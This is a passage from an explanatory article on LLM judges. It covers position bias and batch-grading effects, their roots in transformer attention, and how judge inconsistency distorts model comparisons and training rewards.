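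The replacement texts and grades came from a second batch, which contained the same target with different neighbours. These are the ranges over the five judges and the two harder tasks, harmful comments and science answers:

| Edit made before the target's grade | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Earlier grades replaced with those from the other batch | 7% to 23% |
| Neighbours' texts replaced with those from the other batch | 9% to 26% |
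| Both replaced | 9% to 22% |
| The judge's own earlier grades shuffled | 5% to 19% |
| Earlier grades lowered by one level where possible | 8% to 54% |
| Earlier grades replaced with those the same neighbours received alone | 2% to 12% |
| Each neighbour's text replaced with a dash | 12% to 41% |

Both routes therefore influence the grades. The values of the earlier grades also matter, since lowering them changed up to half of the judge's decisions. Inserting the grades the neighbours received when graded alone had the smallest effect. One possible reason is that some of the influence comes from errors already caused by batch grading, with one distorted grade affecting the next. But these grades also fit the texts above them, and that fit may be why they had less effect.

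The effects of the two routes do not add up. For GLM-4-9B on harmful comments, replacing the grades changed 23% of decisions and replacing the texts changed 20%, but replacing both changed only 15%. Counts of changed decisions need not add up, because one replacement can undo the effect of the other, so Xie and Alanwar also compared probabilities.

Suppose a judge passes the target with probability 0.8. Using the other batch's texts alone lowers this to 0.6, and using its grades alone lowers it to 0.7. If the two effects added, using both would lower it to 0.5. In nine of the ten combinations of judge and task, predictions made this way were off by about as much as if the four versions were unrelated batches.

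The likely reason is that replacing only the texts or only the grades leaves grades that do not belong to the texts above them, while replacing both makes them match again. In 8.7% of 3,991 cases, both matching versions gave probabilities more than 0.2 higher than both mismatched versions, or more than 0.2 lower. A simple sum of the two effects cannot produce this pattern, because the same change of texts would have to raise the probability with one set of grades and lower it with the other. In 95% of these cases, the mismatched versions gave probabilities closer to 0.5, so the mismatch made the judge less certain.

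The 7% to 23% figure therefore includes some disruption from the mismatch and does not measure how much earlier grades matter in an ordinary batch. Xie and Alanwar did not repeat these edits on larger models.

### Why order matters to a transformer

These routes would let answers influence one another even if their order didn't matter. The effect of order comes from attention, the operation that moves information between tokens. In each layer, attention gives every token a weighted average of information from the tokens accessible to it.

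*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces order effects to two parts of attention. The causal mask lets a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, and position encodings make attention depend on the tokens' positions. All other operations in a transformer treat a token the same way wherever it is. Wang and colleagues proved that if both parts treat the answers symmetrically, the output is the same in any order. The answers still influence one another in a model modified this way, so the proof doesn't rule out the output changing when an answer is added, removed or replaced.

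A small example shows what the causal mask does. Take three tokens, each of which spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the third token is an equal mix of all three. In the next layer it again takes a third from each, but the second token is now already half made up of the first. The first token's share rises to 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/9, or 61%. The table shows what the third token contains as layers are added:

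| Network | Share from 1st token | From 2nd | From 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of attention | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Three layers | 79% | 18% | 4% |
| Three layers, each keeping 75% of the token's previous content | 24% | 18% | 58% |

(Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.)

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves the general version of the first three rows. In a network with only attention layers, a causal mask and bounded weights, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows. This is the first token of the whole prompt, so it usually belongs to the instructions, not the first answer. The paper also proves an upper bound on every other token's share, which falls faster for later tokens. This suggests, but does not prove, that early answers keep more influence than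 late ones.

Position encodings have the opposite effect. One type subtracts a penalty from the attention score for every token of distance, so nearby tokens count for more. Wu and colleagues show that the token with the most influence is roughly t/(eᵐ − 1) places back, where t grows with the number of layers and m is the penalty per token. With m = 0.1, that is about 95 places back for t = 10 and 285 for t = 30. Adding layers therefore moves the point of greatest influence towards the start of the prompt, and a stronger penalty moves it towards the end. Rotary encodings, which are more common, have a similar but weaker effect, at least in the simplified case that Wu and colleagues analyse in most detail.

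Real models differ from the first three rows of the table because they have residual connections, which carry each token's previous content forward and add the result of attention to it. The last row imitates this, and there the middle token has the smallest share. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) add residual connections to the theory in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*. They prove that in their model the causal mask moves influence towards the start, while stronger residual connections and encodings that favour nearby tokens move it towards the end. In the networks they studied, the combination often gives a U-shaped curve.

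The theory was compared with the measured influence of each position on the next token in ten trained models, with 3 to 176 billion parameters. On a scale where 1 means that all the influence is at the wrong end, its average error was 0.09, against 0.62 for the attention-only theory. However, the calculation uses the strength of attention in each layer as measured in the trained models, so it cannot fully separate the effect of the design from the effect of training.

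Training seems to matter. Wu and colleagues trained very small networks to look up a label among eight items. When the correct item was equally likely to be in any position, deeper networks favoured early items. A U-shaped curve appeared only when the correct item was more often in both the first and last positions in the training examples.

None of this proves that a judge will prefer a particular answer. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and task performance to future work. More influence on the verdict also doesn't necessarily help an answer, since it might make a poor answer lose by a wider margin.

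The design also cannot determine which slot a judge favours. The tests on pairs showed that judges with a causal mask can favour opposite slots, and Zarei and colleagues found that the favoured slot usually changed with the article's position. A fixed bias towards early or late text would have favoured the same slot wherever the article was.

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, looked for the bias inside 41 open-weight judges. Switching off a few attention heads, the units that carry out attention in parallel within a layer, reduced the judges' position bias by 33% to 54%, while switching off random heads reduced it by about 3%. The causal mask applies to every head, so a bias concentrated in a few of them probably comes largely from training. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that the internal activity of four judges before the verdict could predict which verdicts would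 reverse when the answers were swapped, although this does not show that the activity causes the reversals.

### Habits about labels

Training may also explain why some judges prefer a label such as "A" whichever slot it marks. Li and colleagues describe a token bias towards tokens that were frequent or prominent in the training text. The *JudgeSense* benchmark (cited in Soumik 2026, a separate paper also called *Judging the Judges*) found that eight of nine judges tended to pick A every time in pairwise tasks. That result alone does not show whether they favoured the letter or the slot.

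Some of the measured bias comes from how researchers read the verdict. One low-compute method uses the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the first token of the judge's reply, without generating the rest. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that three Qwen3 judges would have begun with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. Forcing a choice on those pairs returned the answer shown first. This shifted the measured position bias by 42 points but barely changed accuracy in most conditions, so an accuracy check would not reveal the problem.

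A preference for a slot or letter may also appear only when the judge has to pick a winner. Soumik gave five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 50 pairs of identical answers and let them call a tie. No judge's position bias was larger than 0.04 on a scale from −1 to +1. But a tie is an easy choice when the answers are identical, so the same judges might still be biased between different answers of similar quality.

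### Telling the judge to ignore the other answers

Developers often try to solve the problem with an instruction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends telling the judge not to let the order of the answers influence it.

Such an instruction adds text to x in the formula above. It can change the probabilities, but the other answers and the earlier grades remain part of the calculation. As Wu and colleagues point out, the function that sets attention weights cannot reduce any weight exactly to zero. An attention mask can, but a prompt cannot add a mask to the model's calculation. An instruction therefore works only as well as the model has learned to follow it.

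Xie and Alanwar's prompt for science answers included such an instruction, yet decisions still changed with the batch. They did not run the same batches without it, so it may have helped a little. In an earlier study of Chinese comments, they repeated the target comment in the question, and the effect remained. It also remained when they checked that the model could copy the target word for word, so failing to find the right text is not enough to explain the effect.

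Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested a warning about order on 500 pairs of chatbot answers. The prompt explained position bias, stated that the order was arbitrary, and told the judge to reconsider if it was leaning towards the first answer by default. In another version, the judge received no warning but reviewed its verdict for position bias afterwards and then decided again. The table gives the share of pairs on which the same answer won in both orders:

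| Judge | Standard prompt | With the warning | After reviewing its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.874 | 0.856 | 0.918 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.800 | 0.839 | 0.782 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.837 | 0.864 | 0.878 |

The warning made two judges slightly more consistent and one slightly less. These changes amount to roughly 9 to 20 pairs out of 500, so chance could explain part of them. The standard prompt already included an instruction to avoid any potential bias, so the experiment measured what a specific warning adds to a general one. With the specific warning, every judge still gave contradictory verdicts on more than one pair in eight.

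Warnings worked much better against a bias that the judge could find in the text. When Yin and colleagues added invented citations to wrong answers, warning the judge about them raised Gemma's accuracy from 0.510 to 0.748 and Claude's from 0.788 to 0.906. A judge can recognise a citation and discount it, but it can't tell from an answer's wording how much the answer's position has affected the verdict.

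Instructions of this kind can also make judges worse at telling better answers from weaker ones. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) found this when it told judges to ignore citation formatting, source labels and similar cues, although the instructions could reduce the bias. The paper did not test instructions about order, so it is unclear whether those have the same drawback.

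## Can these errors change which model wins?

People use a judge's grades to pick the best of several answers, to compare two groups of answers (such as those from two models), and to reward a model during training. An error that is harmless in one use can change the result in another.

### Picking the best item

Suppose a developer wants to find the best of 30 research proposals, so they put all 30 in one prompt and have a language model accept or reject each. The usual precaution is to repeat this many times, shuffling the proposals each time, and choose the one with the highest acceptance rate. Li and Ding proved that this works under a simple version of their statistical model, in which each verdict is influenced by the one just before it but not by earlier ones.

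Over many random orders, each proposal comes first, follows an acceptance and follows a rejection about as often as any other proposal does. The best proposal is more likely to be accepted than its rivals in each of these cases, so it is also more likely to be accepted on average. Order effects still distort individual verdicts, but they do not consistently favour any one proposal.

The shares are not exactly equal, because a proposal never follows itself and so each one has slightly different predecessors. The proof therefore requires a minimum gap between the long-run acceptance rates of the two best items:

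gap > |β| / (V × (1 − tanh(|β|/4))²)

Here V is the number of items in the batch and β is the effect of the previous verdict. Li and Ding estimated a β of −0.529 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With that value, the gap must exceed 2.3 percentage points in a batch of 30 and 11.7 points in a batch of six. Averaging may still find the best item when the gap is smaller, but the proof does not guarantee it.

The proof also doesn't establish how many batches are enough. Li and Ding simulated a judge with Gemini's estimates and six items. Five items were equal and one was better by 0.66 in log-odds, enough to raise a 50% chance of acceptance to 66%. After 18 shuffled batches, the better item had the highest acceptance rate in only 49.8% of runs, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

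All the candidates must also share every batch, because reshuffling fixed batches does not remove the effect of membership.

### Comparing two groups

To compare two models, a developer usually has a judge grade many answers from each and then compares the acceptance rates. Shuffling the answers and averaging the grades can still put the wrong model ahead, even with unlimited batches.

Take two groups of two answers each. The answers in group A have log-odds of acceptance of −2.5 and 1.5, and those in group B both have −0.5. The average is −0.5 in both groups, but the acceptance rates differ:

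| Group | Log-odds | Chance of acceptance | Average chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.5 and 1.5 | 8% and 82% | 45% |
| B | −0.5 and −0.5 | 38% and 38% | 38% |

The difference comes from the curve that converts log-odds into probabilities. Moving up two units from −0.5 adds 44 percentage points, but moving down two units removes only 30, because the curve flattens as it approaches zero. A group with more varied quality therefore gets a higher acceptance rate when the average answer is below 50%, and a lower one when it is above 50%. If the judge became one unit more lenient on every answer, group A would have log-odds of −1.5 and 2.5 and an acceptance rate of 55%, while group B would have 0.5 twice and a rate of 62%, so group B would win with the same answers.

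The distortion in this example comes from the yes-or-no scale, so a judge that graded each answer alone could produce the same 45% and 38%. Batching can make the distortion larger or smaller, or reverse it, by changing how lenient the judge is.

Li and Ding derived an approximation for what the comparison measures after many batches:

difference in acceptance rates ≈ slope × difference in average quality + ½ × curvature × difference in variance

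Slope and curvature here refer to the curve near the average quality. The full formula also has a term for how lopsided each group is. More batches reduce the random error but leave the variance term unchanged, so a developer who collects more data becomes more confident in a false difference.

They tested this in a simulation with two groups of 15 items that had equal average quality. The standard deviation of quality was 1.27 in one group and 0.11 in the other, an extreme contrast. A fair method would name each group the winner half the time and report a significant difference in about 5% of runs.

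| Simulated judge | Result | 30 batches | 150 batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenced by the last verdict | More varied group named the winner | 83.1% | 98.1% |
| Influenced by the last verdict | False positives | 18.1% | 54.9% |
| Influenced by the last three verdicts | More varied group named the winner | 86.5% | 100% |
| Influenced by the last three verdicts | False positives | 26.0% | 70.5% |

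When the groups had equal variation and a real gap of 0.4 in log-odds, averaging picked the better group in at least 99.8% of runs. Averaging is therefore risky mainly when one model is much more erratic than the other.

Whether the result counts as an error also depends on what the comparison is meant to show. If a company will use only the answers that pass, a model with 45% accepted is more useful to it than one with 38%. But it would be a mistake to conclude from these rates that the first model's answers are better on average.

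Li and Ding also compared two statistical methods that find related terms in statistics papers. Three judges marked 30 pairs of terms as meaningful or not, in 160 shuffled batches. Fifteen of the pairs had been found only by one method, and the other 15 only by the other. An earlier human assessment had favoured the newer method.

| Judge | Newer method's lead in acceptance rate | Conclusion from averages | Conclusion after a model-based correction |
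|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | +9.2 points | Newer method better | Newer method better |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.7 | No clear difference | Newer method better |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.8 | Older method better | No clear difference |

With averages, the winner depended on the judge. The corrected conclusions are less certain. The human assessment came from the paper that introduced the newer method, and Li co-wrote that paper. Gemini also gave the same verdict in every batch for 60% of the pairs. The log-odds of such pairs have no finite estimate without an extra assumption, so the corrected figures depend partly on the one Li and Ding chose.

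A comparison can also go wrong simply because the judge grades one model's answers one at a time and the other's in batches. In Xie and Alanwar's experiment, Qwen3-4B passed 43% of the science answers when it graded them one at a time and 34% of the same answers when it graded them in batches. That difference could make two equally good models appear nine percentage points apart.

### A published comparison that depends on order

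Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, report a case in which reversing the order of the answers changes which model wins. The case compares two judges, Llama-3.1-8B (a general model from Meta) and EvalPlanner-Llama-8B (a Llama model trained for judging). Each judge's score is the share of 350 difficult JudgeBench pairs in which it identified the better answer.

| Order of the answers | Llama-3.1-8B | EvalPlanner-Llama-8B |
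|---|---|---|
| First order | 67.4% | 38.2% |
| Reversed order | 42.3% | 62.8% |
| Correct in both orders | 32.3% | 30.3% |

Testing only the first order would put Llama 29 points ahead, while testing only the second would put EvalPlanner 20 points ahead. The two are almost level when we count only the pairs that a judge got right in both orders.

This is probably because the better answer was in the same slot in most of the pairs. A judge that favors that slot scores high in one order and lower when the answers are swapped. On PPE Correctness, a larger set of answers to problems with checkable solutions, Llama's accuracy was 54.7% in one order and 54.1% in the other, although it changed its verdict on 44.1% of the pairs. If the better answers there were evenly divided between the slots, the errors in one order would balance those in the other.

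*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports an even larger change. The reward model RRM-7B scored 75.8 or 29.6 on a test of instruction following, depending on the order of the answers. That 46-point difference is enough to move a model from the top of many leaderboards to the bottom.

### Rewards in training

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a judge or reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. GRPO, a common method, has the model write a group of answers to each prompt and compares their rewards:

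advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If sharing a prompt makes the judge raise every answer's score by the same amount, the average rises equally and the advantages do not change. A bonus for one slot does change them. Suppose four answers all deserve a 7, but the judge gives the first one 7.1. The first answer's advantage is then 1.73 and the others' are −0.58. A bonus of a full point would give the same advantages because the formula divides by the standard deviation, so even a tiny slot preference becomes a strong training signal when the answers are equally good.

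When all the answers come from the same model and any of them could have been first, much of the effect of position bias is noise over many prompts. The bias is more harmful when an answer's position is linked to its source. If one model's answers always came first in a set of training comparisons, the grader's preference for the first position would teach the new model to imitate that model.

The judge can also rank the whole group in one prompt. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) describes a way to turn such a ranking into rewards, with the ranks counted from 0 and G answers in the group:

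reward = 1 − 2 × rank / (G − 1)

Four answers receive rewards of 1, 0.33, −0.33 and −1, from best-ranked to worst. If showing the answers in a different order makes the judge swap the top two, the reward for each changes by 0.67, even if those answers are almost equally good.

DeepSeek's generalist reward model, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, instead scores each answer in the prompt from 1 to 10. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained it to write its own criteria, criticise the answers and then score them. During training, it earned a reward of 1 when the best answer in a group got the highest score and −1 when it did not. After training, the researchers can have the model score the same answers several times, shuffling them before each round and adding up the scores.

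Scoring the answers together hardly changed DeepSeek-GRM-27B's accuracy. The model identified the most helpful answer in 62.3% of groups when it scored the whole group at once and in 62.1% when it compared the best answer with each of the others in pairs. For harmlessness, the figures were 57.0% and 57.5%. Similar accuracy does not rule out an effect of answer order on the model's choices.

Repeated scoring helped more. Average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 67.9% with one round to 70.6% with eight and 71.0% with 32. The model also wrote new criteria in each round, so shuffling may account for only part of the gain.

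Frohmann and colleagues measured order dependence more directly, using models that scored several responses together. They tested ten random orders of the responses. Before any special training, the top choice was right in some orders and wrong in others on 65.4% of queries. A developer who used one of those orders to choose training examples would often have taught the next model to prefer a worse response.

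### Training judges to be consistent

Whitehouse and colleagues tried to reduce order dependence in an 8-billion-parameter judge by showing it each training pair in both orders, but found that this made little difference on PPE Correctness. Rewarding the judge only if it chose the better answer in both orders worked better.

| Training | Accuracy in one order | Correct in both orders | Verdicts changed by swapping |
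|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-8B) | 54.7% | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| One random order per pair | 58.3% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Both orders | 59.2% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Both orders, reward only if both are correct | 58.4% | 43.9% | 28.7% |

An ordinary accuracy test with the answers in only one order would have favoured the third method over the fourth. Even with the fourth, more than a quarter of the verdicts depended on the order. A version of the judge that scored each answer alone, and so could not be affected by order, ranked 53.8% of the pairs correctly and gave both answers the same score in 9.4%.

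*R³-SQL* (2026) uses a milder rule to train a judge that ranks database queries. The judge gets a reward of 1 for a correct choice and another 0.5 if its choice stays correct when the queries are swapped. Training without such a rule may do little for consistency. In *ConsistRM* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning raised a reward model's score by only 1.4 points on a test that required the same verdict in both orders.

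Frohmann and colleagues developed a similar method for scorers that read many items at once. During training, the scorer receives the same items in two orders. One penalty keeps its scores close to those of a teacher model, and the other increases with the variance between its two scores for each item. If an item scores 0.8 in one order and 0.6 in the other, the variance is 0.01, and the second penalty pulls both scores towards 0.7. Without the first penalty, the scorer became consistent but no longer identified relevant items.

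In one test, another model answered questions using the passages that the scorer had rated highest. Reordering the passages changed 12.5% of the answers with this method, compared with 14.9% to 16.4% with three other methods designed to reduce order effects. For search passages, selections were more stable with a single pass through the trained scorer than with an untrained scorer's ratings averaged over ten orders.

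Reinforcement learning can also reduce a judge's preference for one slot, though a judge that chooses each slot equally often may still be inconsistent. The reward model in *Writing-Zero* (2025) initially favoured the second of two answers, but its choices moved towards an even split during training. The split still varied between training batches until the researchers adjusted the training weights for position bias.

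Better judging does not always produce a better trained model. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on medical and scientific questions, using judges that graded each answer against a list of criteria. The judges checked the criteria either one per call or all in one call, so each batch contained several criteria for one answer, not several answers.

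Checking all the criteria together made the judges less accurate in seven of eight settings. It also produced more tied rewards in seven of eight, and the model learns nothing from a group of answers that all have the same reward. Yet the effect on the trained models was small. Separate checks led to the higher average score in 10 of 16 comparisons and batched checks in six, and the largest difference was 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the comparisons were independent, separate checks would come out ahead in at least 10 of the 16 by chance alone about 23% of the time.

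## When does seeing several answers together improve grading?

The other answers in a prompt can distort a grade, but they can also help the judge set it by showing what strong and weak work on the task looks like. A judge that sees a single answer has only the written criteria, and criteria such as "helpful" or "coherent" do not specify how good an answer must be to earn a 7.

### Ties between separate scores

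Judges that score answers separately often give them the same score. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores, and 66.5% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. Only 16.1% of the pairs tied on the reference scores that came with the data. A finer scale is therefore not enough to prevent ties, since the judge may not use the extra values.

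Ties matter when a developer wants the best of several answers, a task known as best-of-N selection. Landesberg measured how much of the possible benefit the judge delivered:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best answers − quality of random picks)

If random picks average 0.70, the best answers 0.90 and the judge's picks 0.75, the judge gains 0.05 of a possible 0.20, so recovery is 25%. GPT-5 reached 21.0%. Over the whole collection, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, but much of that came from prompts on which all four answers were good or all were poor. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27.

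Landesberg also had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of answers directly. In 3,662 of these pairs, the reference scores favoured one answer but GPT-5's separate scores had tied. GPT-5 now chose a winner in 97.9% of the tied pairs and was right in 78.5%. Its accuracy was 66.3% when the two answers were close and 94.1% when they were far apart. GPT-5 could evidently tell many of these answers apart even though it had scored them equally. Over all 7,000 pairs, direct comparison raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Both figures are higher than they would be without 500 easy pairs in which one answer was deliberately unhelpful.

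Ties are also common when judges score computer programs, and there they are plainly mistakes. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, paired programs that passed every test with programs that failed at least one. Judges scored each program separately from 1 to 5, and they also compared the two directly, in both orders. The fifth column shows how often separate scoring would find the correct program if a coin toss settled the ties:

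| Judge | Separate scores: right | Wrong | Tied | Right, with coin tosses for ties | Direct comparison: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.7% | 9.7% | 51.6% | 64.5% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.5% | 7.6% | 46.9% | 68.9% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5% | 11.4% | 49.2% | 64.0% | 74.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 46.1% | 7.3% | 46.6% | 69.4% | 75.5% |
| DeepCoder-14B | 27.1% | 16.6% | 56.3% | 55.2% | 65.3% |

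For these judges, direct comparison beat separate scores with coin tosses by 5 to 11 points.

When a judge saw two programs together, moving the correct one from one slot to the other changed accuracy by up to 14 points. Such a bias does more harm when one answer has to win several comparisons. AceReason-Nemotron-14B and Qwen3-14B were about equally accurate on single pairs. But when the judge had to prefer a correct program to every incorrect one that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written for the same problem, Qwen3-14B succeeded 37% of the time and AceReason 30%. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to AceReason's position bias.

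In a small test with four answers per prompt, Landesberg found that comparing all six pairs worked less well than scoring each answer separately. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery over 100 prompts was 12.3% with comparisons and 26.2% with separate scores. GPT-5's recovery over 40 prompts was 68.6% with comparisons and 79.8% with separate scores. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. GPT-5's separate scores did far better in this test than in the main one (79.8% against 21.0%), so the two tests must have differed in more than the format. Still, the success of comparison with two answers may not carry over to larger sets.

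### How BatchEval works

Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *BatchEval*, put several texts in one prompt to give the judge a scale. Some batch prompts tell the judge to grade each answer on its own, but this one tells it to compare the texts and then give each a score. The method has five steps:

1. Split the texts at random into batches of ten.
2. Have the judge write a short analysis of every text in a batch, and only then score all ten, with decimals allowed.
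3. Sort all the texts by score and form new batches, each with one text from every tenth of the ranking.
4. Grade the new batches and re-form them again, for five rounds in all.
5. Average each text's five scores.

The batches mixed different items and were not sets of rival answers to one question. In one test, each item was a conversation with a possible next reply, and GPT-4 scored the reply on qualities such as coherence. The table gives the average correlation with human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement:

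| Method | Agreement with people | Cost per reply |
|---|---|---|
| One reply per prompt, 20 scores averaged | 0.682 | 6.9 cents |
| The same, with scored examples in the prompt | 0.700 | 8.6 cents |
| BatchEval | 0.752 | 5.3 cents |
| BatchEval with random batches in every round | 0.731 | 5.3 cents |
| BatchEval with replies of similar quality in each batch | 0.671 | 5.4 cents |

Across four tasks, which also included summaries and stories, BatchEval's agreement with people was on average 0.065 higher than the best single-item method's, at 64% of the cost. The saving depends on how many scores each method averages per text, which was 20 for the single-item methods and five for BatchEval.

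Part of the gain comes from the instability that batches cause. If errors are squared, the scores for any one text obey this rule:

error of the average = average error of the scores − variance of the scores

Suppose people rate a reply 2.0. If the judge gives it 2.4 twice, the average squared error is 0.16, and averaging does not help. If the judge gives it 1.6 and 2.4, the average squared error is still 0.16, but all of it is variance, so the average score is exactly right. Grading a reply alongside different replies in each round pushes its score up in some rounds and down in others, so some of the errors cancel out when the scores are averaged. Yuan and colleagues found that the individual scores were more accurate too, so this cancellation explains only part of the gain.

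Batches of texts of similar quality did slightly worse than single-item grading. As a group, the scores in such a batch were further from the same texts' averages over all rounds. This may be because a judge spreads its scores within each batch, which would mark down some texts even when all of them are good. That would distort comparisons with texts in other batches but not the choice of a winner within the batch, so the result is weak evidence against grading rival answers of similar quality together.

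Batches can also be too large. Agreement generally rose and then fell as batches grew beyond a single text, and Llama-2-13B benefited only from batches of two or three. When Yuan and colleagues had the judge rank the texts before scoring them, agreement fell from 0.752 to 0.734. It returned to 0.751 when they deleted the ranking from the judge's notes and had the judge score the texts again, so the judge had apparently relied too much on its earlier ranking.

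These results come from old models, mainly the June 2023 version of GPT-4. With GPT-3.5, on a different set of dialogues, the gain was only 0.01, from 0.696 to 0.706.

### Later tests of joint grading

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, tested BatchEval with GPT-4o on 450 answers to programming tasks, which two people had also scored. The figures are again correlations with the human scores:

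| Method | Translating code | Writing code | Summarising code |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per prompt, one score | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| One answer per prompt, 20 scores averaged | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| BatchEval | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.22 |

On code writing, BatchEval did better than a single score, but averaging 20 separate scores did just as well. It led only on code translation, and that lead of 0.02 to 0.04 on 150 answers could be chance.

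In *BatchGEMBA* (Larionov and Eger, 2025), judges had to find and classify the errors in translations, and putting two translations in one prompt made their grading much worse. GPT-4o's agreement with people fell from 0.613 to 0.340, and GPT-4o-mini's from 0.455 to 0.342. Larionov and Eger note that models have particular difficulty producing such detailed output for every item at once. BatchEval, by contrast, asked for short analyses and one number per text. Korikov and colleagues asked for only a number per search passage, and got their best ranking by averaging many rounds of reshuffled batches of 30, a procedure close to BatchEval's.

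### A fixed example in place of neighbours

A developer can also give the judge a reference point for its scores without putting rival answers in the same prompt. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, used 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, a test set with one correct and three worse answers per question. The judge scored each answer alone from 1 to 10, and it counted as right only if the correct answer scored higher than all the others. In one version, each prompt also included an answer to a different question, with a score the model had given it beforehand.

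The same example appears beside all four candidates. If it makes the judge stricter, it does so for every candidate, though not necessarily by the same amount. When the answers graded together vary, one candidate may follow an excellent answer and another a poor one. With a fixed example, neither the order of the candidates nor the quality of the other candidates can affect a score. Lail and Markham drew a new example for each question, which is enough for picking the best answer to that question. To compare grades across questions or students, a developer would need to use the same example throughout.

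The examples helped only a little. With one score per answer, GPT-5.4 chose correctly on 71.7% of questions without an example, 72.4% with a good answer as the example, and 73.8% with a poor one. These gains are within the margin of error. Averaging eight scores per answer helped far more, raising accuracy to 81.5% and reducing ties from 20.4% to 4.5%. Adding an example then raised accuracy only to 81.7%. A sentence on what to look for, such as whether the mathematical steps were valid, added 2.1 points even with eight scores.

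Averaging several scores can break ties, as joint grading can, but it does not always break them correctly. When Landesberg averaged five scores per answer on 500 prompts, the share of prompts with a tie for the top score fell from 99% to 29%, but the share on which the judge found the best answer rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

### Large batches of tweets and bills

Seeing several texts together can help a judge sort them into categories, because the other texts can clarify the boundaries between categories. Pipal and colleagues had models classify tweets in four ways, and they call batches of 25 to 100 safe because accuracy held up at those sizes. When sorting tweets into six topics, several models became more accurate as the batches grew, possibly because the other tweets made the topics easier to tell apart. On the simpler question of whether a tweet was relevant at all, most models lost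 5 to 9 points by the time batches reached 1,000. The gain on topics is uncertain, because it comes from 611 tweets in a single order, and each model processed the largest batches in only one or two calls.

Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026), in *Navigating the Prompt Space*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash assign the titles of bills in the US Congress to policy topics. They tried five batch sizes, and in more than half of their prompt designs, a larger batch was more accurate than one title per prompt. This is only weak support for batching, because even if batch size made no difference, one of the four larger sizes would be the most accurate about four times out of five.

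Both studies measured overall performance, which Xie and Alanwar found can hold steady while many individual labels change with the batch. Such changes are acceptable if they cancel out and a researcher wants to know what share of tweets concerns each topic, but not if they change a student's grade.

### When comparison is worth its order effects

Comparing answers suits relative decisions, such as choosing which of four answers to show a user. An exam has a fixed pass mark, and one student's grade should not depend on another's work, so it is safer to set the scale by using the same reference answer for everyone.

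Even for choosing a winner, comparison can help most where separate scores tie. Without it, a coin toss would settle the tie, so the judge only has to be right more than half the time. Suppose a developer has 100 tied pairs and has the judge compare each in both orders. The judge picks the same answer both times in 70 pairs and is right in 56 of them. Coin tosses settle the other 30 and get about 15 right. The total is about 71 correct, compared with about 50 from coin tosses alone, even though the judge changed its pick with the order in 30% of the pairs. There is less room for improvement where separate scores differ. In the test with computer programs, Qwen3-14B gave the correct program the higher score in 86% of the pairs that did not tie.

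The cost of comparing answers in pairs rises quickly with the number of answers. Four answers make six pairs, or twelve calls if the judge grades each pair in both orders. For the same money, a developer could average three separate scores per answer, or more if the prompts are long.

Scoring many texts on one scale differs from choosing a winner. The best results for scoring came from batches of about ten that mixed good and poor texts and changed in every round. A developer who grades each text only once, in whatever batches are convenient, gets the full order effects because there are no repeated scores to average.

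## Does grading each answer alone solve the problem?

When a prompt holds only one answer, the formula for a batch of grades shrinks to a single factor:

p(y | x) = p(y₀ | x₀)

When each answer is graded alone, x₀ is the answer and y₀ is its grade. The judge sees no other answers or earlier grades, and every answer appears in the same position. Separability therefore follows from the format, whether the judge is weak or strong.

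Small changes in wording can still alter a grade, and so can random sampling. When Xie and Alanwar renamed the labels in single-item prompts, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B each changed 2.1% of their decisions on harmful comments. But these changes don't depend on other students' answers. If a student appeals or submits late, a teacher can grade that answer under the same conditions as everyone else's, without rebuilding a batch.

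All of this requires a new context for each answer, as Temkit also recommends, and not a running conversation.

### More independent, but not always more accurate

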